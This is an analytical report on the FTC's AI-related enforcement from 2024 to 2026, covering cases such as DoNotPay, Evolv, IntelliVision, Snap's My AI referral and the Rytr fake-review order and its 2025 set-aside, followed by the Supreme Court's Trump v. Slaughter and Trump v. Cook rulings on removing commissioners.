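By September 2024 the commission had two Republicans again, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson. That month the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. The commission approved four of them 5–0, all involving false claims.

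DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address. It agreed to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers and stop claiming, without evidence, that its service could replace a professional.

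The other three unanimous cases were about schemes that sold online stores or training in how to run them. Ascend Ecom allegedly took at least $25 million from customers and FBA Machine more than $15.9 million, while Ecommerce Empire Builders charged up to $35,000 for a store. All three promised large incomes and advertised AI, but few buyers earned what they were promised. The FTC would have had a case without the AI, because it could rely on Section 5 and on an older rule that requires sellers of business opportunities to have evidence for their earnings claims.

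The fifth case was against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate product reviews. The FTC accused Rytr of supplying the means to deceive. The vote was 3–2, with both Republicans opposed.

The Republican commissioners explained their votes in the DoNotPay case. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, said he was "happy to vote" for the complaint because it held an AI company to the same standard of honesty as any other business, but added that "Congress has not given us power to regulate AI standing alone". Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that consumers will benefit from AI only if they can trust what companies say about it. Lina Khan, the Democratic chair, joined Holyoak's statement.

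### A weapons scanner and a claim of "zero bias"

Evolv Technologies sold AI-powered scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals and claimed the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. The FTC alleged in November 2024 that the scanners had flagged laptops and water bottles and missed a seven-inch knife that was later used in a stabbing at a school. When school officials raised the sensitivity, half the alarms were false.

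All five commissioners voted for the case, but the Republicans, Holyoak and Ferguson, disagreed about the part of the remedy that let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC had sued under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows injunctions against violations that are happening or about to happen. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court had unanimously held that the section does not let the agency recover money for past violations. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) argued that freeing schools from future payments was in effect a refund and that the FTC had no power to rewrite the contracts. Ferguson thought the provision was "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority but lawful because, in his view, enforcing a contract won by deception is itself a continuing violation, and the order only stopped future collections.

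In December 2024 the commission voted 5–0 again, this time against IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software. The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for its claim of "zero gender or racial bias" and had trained its software on about 100,000 people, not the millions it advertised.

The bias claim was politically awkward because commissioners might have seemed to endorse one definition of bias. The software's rates of false matches and missed matches differed by race and sex, but Ferguson did not accept that such differences necessarily amount to bias. He supported the charge because IntelliVision had used the word "bias" without defining it. Under the FTC's deception standard, a company must be able to support every reasonable meaning customers might take from its claim, and equal error rates were one such meaning.

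### The Snap referral

On January 16, 2025, four days before the change of President, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department. The complaint alleged that Snapchat's My AI chatbot had caused "risks and harms" to young users. The commission does not normally disclose a referral before the complaint is filed in court, but it said that doing so was in the public interest.

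The FTC recorded a 3–0 vote to issue the announcement, with Ferguson and Holyoak absent. The three who voted were Democrats, according to MediaPost's *Snap's My AI Poses Risk To Young Users, FTC Alleges*. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called the meeting "farcical" and said the complaint misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. He promised a fuller explanation if the Justice Department filed the complaint.

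Ferguson's objection is hard to assess because the complaint remained secret. His First Amendment argument is presumably that the chatbot's replies are protected speech, in which case a penalty for harmful replies would need a strong justification. A complaint about how Snap tested the chatbot, or what it told parents, would be easier to defend. Snap said the FTC lacked "concrete evidence", according to Reuters' *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot* (2025).

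On the same day as the Snap announcement, all five commissioners voted to make the DoNotPay order final, the FTC (2025) later reported.

### Which cases won votes from both parties

| Case | Announced | Subject | Vote | Republicans in favor | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | January 2021 | Data | 5–0 | 3 of 3 | Order in force |
| WW/Kurbo | March 2022 | Data | 5–0 | 2 of 2 | Order in force |
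| Rite Aid | December 2023 | Harm from the product | 3–0 | None in office | Order in force, but the stores have closed |
| DoNotPay | September 2024 | False claims | 5–0 | 2 of 2 | Order in force |
| Three online-store schemes | September 2024 | False claims | 5–0 each | 2 of 2 | FTC continued the lawsuits |
| Rytr | September 2024 | Harm from the product | 3–2 | 0 of 2 | FTC set the order aside |
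| Evolv | November 2024 | False claims | 5–0 | 2 of 2 | Order in force |
| IntelliVision | December 2024 | False claims | 5–0 | 2 of 2 | Order in force |
| Snap | January 2025 | Harm from the product | 3–0 | 0 of 2 (both absent) | No lawsuit |

Every Republican commissioner in office voted for all the cases about false claims or data. None voted for any of the three cases about harmful products, though only two of those were a real test of Republican support.

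The likely reason is that false-claim cases require the least judgment about AI itself. The FTC compares an advertisement with what the product does, and commissioners can agree that the two don't match without agreeing on how the product should work. The data cases are similar, because the FTC compares a company's conduct with the company's own promise or with a statute. Under the unfairness test, commissioners must weigh a product's harms against its benefits, which is closer to regulating AI as such, the power that Ferguson said Congress had not granted.

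This pattern is based on few cases, and the same two Republicans cast all their party's votes from 2024 on. The 5–0 votes also included some disagreement, such as Holyoak's partial dissent on Evolv.

### After January 2025

Ferguson became chair on January 20, 2025. Khan left soon afterward, and in March Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats. The commission then had only Republican members, who could handle the cases they inherited as they chose.

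The FTC announced the final DoNotPay order on February 11, 2025 (MLex, *US FTC finalizes order over bogus 'robot lawyer' AI claims*, 2025). In April, the new Republican majority gave final approval to a settlement with accessiBe that the Democrats had announced in early January. The order required the company, which had claimed that its AI tool could make any website accessible to people with disabilities, to pay $1 million.

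The new majority also continued the lawsuits against the online-store schemes. In May 2025 the owner of Ecommerce Empire Builders agreed to a court order that banned him from selling business opportunities and made him turn over assets for refunds, according to the FTC. The SEC's new majority, by contrast, dropped the crypto lawsuits it had inherited.

The FTC's new cases that year used the same theory. The agency accused Workado of advertising an AI detector as 98.3% accurate when its own tests had found 53.2% on non-academic writing, and made its order against the company final in August. The investigation probably began under Khan, because its file number is in the same series as those of DoNotPay, Rytr and Snap. In August the FTC also sued Air AI, which had claimed that its "conversational AI" could replace human customer service staff and make money for the small businesses that bought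 it. They settled in March 2026, according to Mealey's *FTC, AirAI Entities Reach Agreement Over Misrepresentation Claims* (2026).

In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), the FTC's head of consumer protection, cited Workado, Air AI and Cleo AI as examples of a "pro-growth approach". (Cleo AI is a cash-advance company whose case was about misleading customers.) He argued that people will adopt a new technology more widely if the FTC stops deception. Holyoak and Khan had made much the same argument in 2024, and Mufarrige had been Holyoak's chief of staff. But all three of his examples came after the majority changed, so the speech does not show approval of the Democrats' orders. The only earlier AI order he discussed was Rytr's, which the commission had set aside in December 2025.

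In the speech, Mufarrige also described continued enforcement of the children's privacy law, including a $10 million penalty against Disney. The AI cases of 2025 were about sales claims, not training data, so the majority had no occasion to order model deletion. The FTC also did not plan the kind of rule Chopra had wanted. In January 2026, Mufarrige said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its rulemaking, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider.

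### Questions about companion chatbots

On September 11, 2025, the FTC returned to the concern behind the Snap complaint and ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies for a study without accusing them of breaking the law. The FTC said it asked, among other things, how the companies enforce age limits and what they do with personal information from conversations.

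The FTC voted 3–0 to open the inquiry, and Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* noted that the commission had no Democrats. Meador, one of the three commissioners, began his *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) with the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had allegedly discussed suicide with ChatGPT at length before he killed himself.

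Both majorities were worried about how chatbots affect young people, but the Democrats alleged a violation without publishing the complaint, while the Republicans asked for information first. A study does not commit the FTC to a legal theory, so it avoids the First Amendment question that Ferguson had raised. It also requires nothing new of the companies except answers, which a later majority could use to bring cases or ignore.

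### Orders that nobody asked to reopen

A company can petition the FTC to reopen an administrative order if the law, the facts or the public interest has changed, and the agency must decide within 120 days. If no company petitions and the commission does not act on its own, the order stays in force even if the current majority disagrees with it.

This objection is reasonable for the older orders. Everalbum's main duty was to delete its models, and reopening the order would not bring them back. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025. DoNotPay and IntelliVision mainly have to avoid unsupported claims, which the law already required, so they would gain little from petitioning to reopen their orders. The WW/Kurbo, Rite Aid and Evolv settlements are court orders, so a judge would have to approve any change.

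The objection is weaker for the cases that were unfinished in January 2025. The new majority could have rejected the accessiBe settlement or abandoned the lawsuits against the online-store schemes, and did neither. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House also told the FTC to review its past orders for burdens on AI innovation. The majority's new cases against Workado and Air AI are better evidence, because inertia can't explain them. They show that the FTC kept the theory of false claims, but not that the new majority would have approved every earlier order.

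A better test would be an order that imposes a continuing burden and was adopted over the dissent of commissioners who later became the majority. Among the FTC's AI orders, only the one against Rytr clearly meets both conditions.

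## The Rytr order: a split vote in 2024, set aside in 2025

Rytr sold an online writing assistant that used generative AI to draft 43 kinds of text, including emails, blog posts and story plots. From April 2021 it also drafted customer reviews. A user picked a language, a tone such as "critical" or "funny" and a level of creativity, then typed a few words about the product and received up to three drafts. A $29 monthly subscription removed the free version's limit on the amount of text. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Rytr earned $3.8 million from all its tools in the year to May 2023.

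The commission alleged that Rytr added details its users had not supplied, so the reviews would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them. When one user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo", Rytr produced a review by a delighted dog owner whose pet now shed less and had a shinier coat. When another user asked about a roof inspection, the draft described its author as a roofer by trade.

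### The majority's case

The first charge was that Rytr gave its subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. Under this doctrine, a company can violate Section 5 by supplying someone else with the means to mislead consumers, even if it doesn't mislead them directly. The doctrine dates from *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), in which a manufacturer had falsely labeled its clothing as wool. The Supreme Court held the manufacturer responsible for the deception of shoppers, even though the retailers knew the labels were false. The second charge was unfairness. The commission alleged that shoppers could not tell Rytr's reviews from real ones, that honest businesses would lose sales, and that the service had almost no legitimate use.

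The majority's best evidence was the number of reviews. Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000. One generated over 83,000 for specific moving and packing services. Another generated over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, or more than 1,260 a day. These counts may overstate how often people used the tool, since one request could return three drafts. But even at three drafts per request, 83,000 reviews would take about 28,000 requests, far more than one customer's real experiences with movers could explain.

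Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations and paid nothing. It agreed for 20 years not to sell any service dedicated to generating reviews or advertised for that purpose, but it could keep selling its general writing tools.

Public comments split roughly between consumer groups and the technology industry. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group, argued that fake reviews make markets less efficient and that AI had worsened the problem. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and two technology trade associations objected that the commission was punishing a company for a service that other people might misuse. In its replies, the FTC (2024) called the case "narrowly focused on the facts" and denied that every review-writing service would break the law. It also rejected requests to make Rytr block bulk prompts and keep records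 of its training data. The commission finalized the order on December 16, 2024, by the same 3–2 vote as the complaint.

### The dissents

Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak divided the work, with Ferguson answering the deception charge and Holyoak the unfairness charge. Each joined the other's statement.

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) argued that courts and the commission had traditionally confined the means and instrumentalities doctrine to two kinds of case. In the first, the product was itself deceptive or had only illegal uses, such as mislabeled art or the punchboards that stores once used to sell goods by illegal lottery. In the second, a company gave sellers misleading marketing material, as pyramid scheme organizers do. Rytr had made no false statements, and a customer could use its tool to draft an honest review. Ferguson wrote that, on the majority's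 theory, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be breaking the law too.

Ferguson accepted that a company could be liable for supplying a product with both lawful and unlawful uses, but only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to deceive. His best support was the commission's own decision earlier in 2024 to drop a means and instrumentalities clause from a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. Commenters had warned that the clause would make unwitting suppliers liable, and the commission then proposed a new version that required knowledge. He also argued that regulating such a young technology was premature and that the First Amendment protects tools that help people write.

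In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) pointed out that the commission had no evidence that anyone had posted even one of the reviews. The majority assumed that users copied the drafts without checking them, yet Rytr offered up to three versions, which suggests that it expected users to choose and edit. She also faulted the majority for ignoring benefits. For example, a draft review of a dog shampoo that mentions shedding might remind the owner that the shampoo had made shedding worse, which could lead to a more useful review. She also argued that the commission was using settlements to advance theories that courts would probably reject, and that companies would change their behavior anyway because they study settlements.

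The dissenters were right that the complaint had a serious gap. The majority never alleged that Rytr knew or should have known what its heaviest users were doing, although the usage figures came from Rytr's own records. But neither dissenter rebutted those figures. Ferguson did not discuss them, even though they are the closest thing in the complaint to the knowledge he required. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that several of the high-volume examples "seem likely to have been fake if used". The unfairness test also covers practices that are *likely* to cause injury, so the lack of a posted review weakened the unfairness charge but did not necessarily defeat it. A judge might have found the complaint inadequate and let the commission file a better one, but Rytr settled, so no judge considered it.

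### How the commission undid the order

On December 22, 2025, the commission voted 2–0 to set the order aside. Holyoak had left and Trump had dismissed the Democrats, so the only members were Ferguson, now chair, and Mark Meador, both Republicans.

The commission can reopen an order without a petition, on the same grounds of changed facts, changed law or the public interest. It normally has to send the company an order to show cause, which sets out the proposed change and the reasons for it. The company has 30 days to answer. If it does not object, or if its objections raise no dispute about facts, the commissioners can decide based on the written record.

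Rytr agreed to the change and gave up its right to notice, so the commission skipped these steps. Consumer groups had been able to comment on the settlement in 2024, but the procedure for changing an order gives only the company a right to answer. The FTC Act also allows only those whom an order restrains to appeal it. Nobody defended the 2024 order in the proceeding or was in a good position to challenge its removal in court.

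The commission relied only on the public interest, since neither the facts nor the law had changed. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites court decisions from 1929 and 1967 for the view that the commission has broad discretion over what the public interest requires and faces no higher standard when it reopens a case than when it first brought it. The commission reasoned that because the complaint described no violation, the original order did not benefit consumers and therefore unduly burdened AI innovation.

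Most of the document therefore concerns the complaint. The commission listed three situations in which it or the courts had recognized means and instrumentalities liability, and found that Rytr's conduct fit none of them.

| Recognized situation | Earlier example | Why the commission found no match |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material | Misleading list prices that retailers repeated to shoppers | Rytr created no such material, and the complaint identified no false review that anyone had used |
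| The product is deceptive in itself | Punchboards for illegal lotteries | People could use the tool to draft honest reviews |
| The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break Section 5 | A clockmaker that licensed its trademark to a company it knew was misleading buyers | The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any deception, or that anyone had published the reviews |

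On unfairness, the commission found that the 2024 majority had not adequately alleged actual or likely injury and had dismissed the tool's benefits without evidence.

Much of this came from the dissents. The commission turned Ferguson's two traditional categories and his knowledge requirement into the three situations. It also quoted his list of pencils and printers and his warning that the theory "risks strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". The unfairness section follows Holyoak's argument. The commission left out Ferguson's First Amendment objection.

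The commission understated the case it was rejecting in two places. It described the usage records as showing "hundreds or even thousands of reviews" by some users, when the largest figure in the complaint was 83,000. It also wrote that the complaint acknowledged an honest use for the tool, drafting a review that the user could then edit. The paragraph it cited mentions only that Rytr produced genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort, and the idea of an editable first draft came from the dissenters.

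The commission did not estimate what the order had cost Rytr or any other company. The burden on Rytr was probably small, because it had stopped offering the review tool by the time the settlement was announced, and the ban did not cover its other products. Other developers may have felt more pressure, as Holyoak had warned, but the commission presented no evidence of that.

### Party, the White House, the complaint or the company

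Party control offers a simple explanation for the reversal. Two Republicans voted against the order, their party won a majority, and one of them led the commission that set it aside. But the same commission kept the false-claims orders that Republicans had supported under Khan, so it was not canceling Democratic work indiscriminately. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), a review of the FTC's AI enforcement, mentions no other AI order that the commission has set aside. Party also mattered more generally, because the new majority was unusually willing to reopen old cases. One lawyer counted more reopenings in 2025 than in any earlier year (*No More Rytr's Block*, Advertising Law Updates, 2025).

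The White House's AI Action Plan had called for reviewing all FTC orders and changing any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025) counted more than a dozen orders open to review. It also quoted Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection under Khan and predicted a "free-for-all for the most connected companies". The Rytr case does not support this prediction, because Rytr was small. But the plan also covered investigations, which the FTC can close quietly, so any such favors may not appear in the public record.

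It is less clear that the plan obliged the commission to act. Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025), in *President Trump's AI Action Plan*, note that it is not formally binding. In the text reproduced by AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the review appears under "Recommended Policy Actions", but the commission wrote that the plan "requires" it. This departed from custom. According to IAPP's *Can consumer protection enforcement unduly burden AI innovation*, earlier Presidents had avoided even appearing to give the FTC direct orders, and Biden's executive order on AI offered only general encouragement. In its announcement, the FTC also called the Rytr order a "violation" of Trump's executive order on AI, which Trump signed more than five weeks after the Rytr order became final.

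Ferguson had reached his conclusion long before the plan existed. In January 2025, shortly before he became chair, he dissented from part of an FTC staff report on partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, he found the report useful but objected to a section in which staff speculated about the effects on competition. In support, he quoted his own Rytr dissent, which said the country should give the AI industry room to realize its full potential. The White House therefore did not need to persuade him, but its plan probably affected the timing, since he had been chair for eleven months before the commission acted. The plan also supplied an official reason. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls the decision the first FTC action to carry out the plan.

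The weakness of the complaint best explains why the commission chose this order to set aside. When the plan came out, IAPP had already identified Rytr as ripe for review, because most of the other AI cases had support from both parties. Lawyers had also considered the legal theory unusual. According to *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, the case was new because the FTC held a company directly liable for its customers' potential misuse, not because it involved AI. Even so, the order would have stayed in force under a majority that accepted the theory.

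Rytr's consent made the decision quick, but the FTC does not lift an order just because its subject asks. Two weeks earlier, it had refused to cancel or relax a 2021 order banning Scott Zuckerman from the surveillance business. Zuckerman was the chief executive of SpyFone, an app that let buyers secretly monitor other people's phones. The FTC found no change in the facts or the law that justified reopening the case, and it concluded that keeping the order was still in the public interest. Two Democrats and two Republicans had approved that order unanimously. EPIC's *FTC Denies Stalkerware CEO's Attempt to Evade Consent Decree* (2025) dates the refusal to December 8.

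The SpyFone comparison is useful but imperfect. In the same month, the same commission considered two orders, one adopted with support from both parties and one adopted over Republican dissents. The people bound by each order were willing to have it set aside, but the commission set aside only the contested one. However, SpyFone did not sell an AI product, so the Action Plan gave the commission no reason to act, and secret surveillance is a much less sympathetic business than a writing assistant. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the vote from that of the legal theory, because Ferguson and Holyoak voted no because they rejected the theory.

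A company's consent probably affects the commission's ability to change an order more than its desire to change one. Loosening an order usually suits the company, so the process can end almost as soon as the commissioners agree. A company that faces a stricter order will fight it. The FTC proposed tighter restrictions on Meta in May 2023, and IAPP described that proceeding as still under way in July 2025. Consent orders are therefore easier to relax than to strengthen, whichever party is in charge.

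### What a later commission would inherit

Rytr is free to offer its review tool again. A Democratic majority could not easily restore the old order, because that order depended on Rytr's agreement. The majority could file a new complaint, since no court dismissed the first with prejudice, but it would need new conduct or better evidence. A complaint showing that a company knew its customers were posting false reviews, or ignored clear signs of it, could succeed under the commission's 2025 reasoning.

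The 2025 order's reading of Section 5 does not bind later commissioners. They would have to explain a change, but the order leaves them ample room to make one, because the commission recognized "at least" three situations and did not rule out a fourth. Courts can also reject its reading. Even so, companies will use the order as long as it stands. *Rewriting Rytr*, by the law firm Reed Smith, describes it as a roadmap for arguing against means and instrumentalities claims. A future FTC lawyer who brings such a claim would have to explain why the agency's own analysis was wrong.

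The public-interest finding is even easier to abandon, because it depends on the commissioners' judgment and on a White House plan that the next President can withdraw.

Other parts of the reasoning come from law that no commission can change. The unfairness test is in the statute, so a later majority would still have to meet it. Older appeals court rulings on means and instrumentalities also remain in force. They give some support to Ferguson's knowledge requirement, particularly the 1963 clockmaker ruling, *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC*. But neither he nor the 2025 commission cited a Supreme Court decision under Section 5 that requires knowledge whenever a product has honest uses. His Supreme Court examples, about video recorders and file-sharing software, were copyright cases. A later commission could therefore argue for a looser standard and ask a court to decide.

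Both majorities agreed that fake reviews harm consumers. About five weeks before the Rytr complaint, the FTC issued a rule against fake reviews, including those written by AI, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges*. All five commissioners, including Ferguson and Holyoak, voted for it. About half an hour after announcing that it had set aside the Rytr order, the FTC announced warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of that rule, Reed Smith reported. Businesses that post fake reviews therefore still face civil penalties.

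## The end of protected commissioners, 2025 to June 2026

Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, two of the three Democrats who had voted for the Rytr order, had terms that ran past December 2025, when the FTC set the order aside. If Trump had not dismissed them in March, the vote would probably have been 2–2, which would have left the order in force. The dismissals may not have decided the case, because the Republicans could have avoided a tie by voting before Melissa Holyoak left that fall. But the dismissals directly challenged a 1935 Supreme Court precedent that forbade them.

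### What *Humphrey's Executor* protected

William Humphrey was a conservative Republican on the FTC who had publicly accused the agency of spreading socialist propaganda. Franklin Roosevelt wanted a commissioner who supported the New Deal. When Humphrey refused to resign in 1933, Roosevelt fired him in a one-line letter that gave no reason, although the FTC Act allowed dismissal only for specific faults. Humphrey died soon afterward, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary, which is why the case is called *Humphrey's Executor*.

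Roosevelt had good reason to expect to win. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court had ruled that a President could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former President, had written broadly about the power to remove officials who carry out the law. But in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court unanimously limited that power to "purely executive" officers. The justices reasoned that the FTC mostly helped Congress, by investigating and reporting, and the courts, by recommending antitrust remedies. They called this work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and held that Congress could protect the people who did it.

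After 1935 a President could still influence the FTC's budget and fill its vacancies, but could not dismiss a member over a vote. Congress copied this protection for dozens of agencies. The laws that created the FCC and the SEC do not include it, probably because Congress passed them in 1934, when *Myers* was the Court's most recent ruling on removal. Presidents and courts generally treated SEC commissioners as protected anyway.

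Protected commissioners still faced pressure, because they needed the President's nomination to serve another term. In August 2020, Trump withdrew the nomination of Michael O'Rielly, a Republican FCC commissioner, days after O'Rielly publicly questioned government pressure on how private companies publish speech.

### An executive order and two dismissals

On February 18, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which extended White House supervision to the independent commissions. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, had reviewed major rules from ordinary executive agencies since 1981, but earlier Presidents had exempted the commissions. The order ended that exemption, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. It also required chairs to coordinate their priorities with the White House, let the budget office adjust how commissions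 spend their money, and barred staff from taking legal positions that contradict the President's or the Attorney General's.

The review covers significant rules and policy documents, not cases against individual companies, so the FTC could still settle with a company like DoNotPay without sending the settlement to the White House. The parts on priorities, money and legal positions do affect enforcement. A protected commissioner could have voted as before, because the President could not lawfully punish a commissioner for a vote.

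When Trump took office, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. Lina Khan's departure left it split 2–2, and Trump's nominee for her seat, Mark Meador, was waiting for a Senate vote. On March 18 Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Slaughter and Bedoya. He accused neither of any fault listed in the statute. He wrote to them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. Trump had first nominated Slaughter in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed her unanimously. The dismissals served mainly to remove the minority, since Meador took office in April and would have given the Republicans a majority anyway.

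Both Democrats sued, though Bedoya later dropped out to look for other work. On July 17 a federal judge in Washington ruled for Slaughter and ordered the government to let her return. On September 2 the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 not to suspend that ruling. The majority thought the government had almost no chance of winning its appeal, since the Supreme Court had already decided the same question about the same agency. Judge Neomi Rao dissented, arguing that the precedent did not cover an agency with so much executive power.

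In *Trump v. Wilcox* (May 2025), the Supreme Court had already let Trump's dismissals at two other agencies take effect while the lawsuits continued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court reasoned that the government faced a greater risk of harm if a dismissed officer kept exercising power than the officer faced from being kept out of office. On September 22, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025), the Court let Slaughter's dismissal take effect too and agreed to hear the case before the appeals court ruled, over a dissent by Justice Elena Kagan.

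Apart from a few days in July and September, Slaughter was out of office from March 2025 onward, although the precedent in her favor was still formally the law. Even if she had won in June 2026, she would still have missed the votes on the chatbot inquiry and the Rytr order.

### The majority's argument

The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by a 6–3 vote on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts based the majority opinion on Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one President. He reasoned that one person cannot carry out every federal law, so the President works through officers who use his power rather than their own. If they could use it against his wishes, voters could not fairly hold him responsible for the results. Roberts concluded that a President must be able to dismiss such officers for any reason.

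For historical support, Roberts relied on a 1789 debate in the First Congress about who could remove the head of the new foreign affairs department. Congress settled on wording that assumed the President already had that power. Roberts took this as early agreement that the Constitution gives the President the removal power, so Congress cannot limit it, just as it cannot limit his power to pardon.

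Roberts then turned to the FTC, whose work now involves about 80 statutes. The agency writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues in federal court for penalties that have reached billions of dollars. He classed all three as executive power. In 1988 the Court had already remarked that the FTC's powers, even as they stood in 1935, would now count as executive "at least to some degree". That left little of the reasoning in *Humphrey's Executor*, and the majority overruled what remained.

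Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the precedent for ninety years when designing agencies. Roberts answered that Congress cannot acquire another branch's power through long use, and that officials the President cannot control often become more dependent on Congress. Slaughter also proposed that courts uphold any reasonable limit on removal. Roberts objected that Congress could then take the Environmental Protection Agency, or most of the Justice Department, out of the President's control.

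### Gorsuch's warning and Sotomayor's dissent

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but thought the ruling left a serious problem. Congress gave the commissions power to make rules and decide disputes, perhaps because it believed no President could fully control them. Now, he wrote, "the pen ultimately rests in the President's hand". He imagined a company out of favor with the White House that survives an FCC investigation, then faces an FTC rule against one of its long-standing practices and a prosecution for a new crime defined by the SEC. Congress gave these powers away by simple majority but may need two thirds of each chamber to take them back, because a President can veto the attempt.

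Gorsuch wanted the courts to respond by reading the commissions' powers more narrowly. One of his examples of a broad grant was the FTC's authority to define and ban "unfair or deceptive" practices, on which most of its AI cases rest. No other justice joined his opinion, but the Sixth Circuit had already used one of the doctrines he recommended, which requires clear authorization from Congress, when it suspended the FCC's net neutrality order in August 2024. The familiar deception cases would probably survive narrower readings, but newer uses of the unfairness test, such as the Rite Aid case, would be more vulnerable.

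Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, disputed the history. The Constitution does not mention removal except by impeachment. She argued that the 1789 debate was about whether the President needed the Senate's consent to dismiss someone, not whether Congress could restrict his reasons. She wrote that nearly every scholar who has studied the episode agrees, including some who favor strong presidential control. Roberts answered that the two questions are the same, since Congress cannot restrict a power that the Constitution gives to the President.

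Much of the disagreement depends on that answer. If the Constitution makes removal a fixed part of executive power, the scholars' narrower reading of 1789 matters little. If the President has that power only by default, Congress can set conditions on it, as it did for railroad regulators in 1887 and for many agencies afterward, in laws signed by more than a dozen Presidents. The text doesn't settle this, so Sotomayor's strongest point is that the Court should have left such an uncertain question to the elected branches and its own precedent.

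### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the justices protected one group of officials, the governors of the Federal Reserve. In August 2025 Trump had tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office, which she denies. No President had tried to fire a governor in the central bank's 111 years. The law allows removal only "for cause", and lower courts let her stay in office while she sued.

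The Supreme Court's 5–4 decision in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) kept Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office for the time being. Roberts wrote the majority opinion, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three justices who dissented in *Slaughter*. They held that Trump had to tell Cook the evidence against her and give her a chance to respond, and that the cause for removal must be substantial. They did not decide whether she had done anything wrong. They also upheld the law protecting governors from removal without cause. The First Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 whose directors answered only to private shareholders, and Roberts concluded that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition of keeping monetary policy away from political interference.

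*Cook* is hard to reconcile with *Slaughter* if the test is what an agency does. The Federal Reserve's board writes binding rules for banks and can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, and Roberts had treated the same kinds of activity at the FTC as plainly executive. Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the early banks set no monetary policy and had no power over other banks, so they are a poor historical model for a modern regulator. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the rulings and thought the Court should not have reached the question, according to the Congressional Research Service. Sotomayor, who joined the majority in *Cook*, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why only monetary policy should qualify.

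The majority argues that history helps define executive power, and that a practice from 1791 is strong evidence of what the founders accepted. Kavanaugh added that doubt about the central bank's independence could unsettle the world economy, and the government had not challenged the protection. The history fits the Federal Reserve's role in setting interest rates much better than its role in supervising banks. Roberts seems to have recognized the problem, because he wrote in a footnote that the Court was not suggesting Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy. Congress therefore could not safely get around *Slaughter* by assigning AI enforcement to the Federal Reserve. None of the three commissions has a similar predecessor, and the oldest, the FTC, dates from 1914.

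### What the ruling left in place

The Court struck down only the FTC's for-cause removal protection. The laws governing the FCC and the SEC had no such protection, but the ruling removed the basis for treating their members as protected. The table shows what the justices wrote about the commissions' other features.

| Feature | What the justices wrote | Effect after June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Party cap | The majority did not rule on it. Sotomayor wrote that a President can evade it by firing the other party's members. | One party can hold at most three seats, but the other party has no guaranteed seats. |
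| Fixed terms | Roberts accepted that Congress can limit an officer's term if the President can end it early. In *Cook* he called such a term a ceiling, not a floor. | A term sets when a member must normally leave or win reappointment, but does not guarantee service until then. |
| Senate confirmation | The majority wrote that the Senate decides whether to confirm the President's choices. | A President can empty a seat alone but normally needs the Senate to fill it. |
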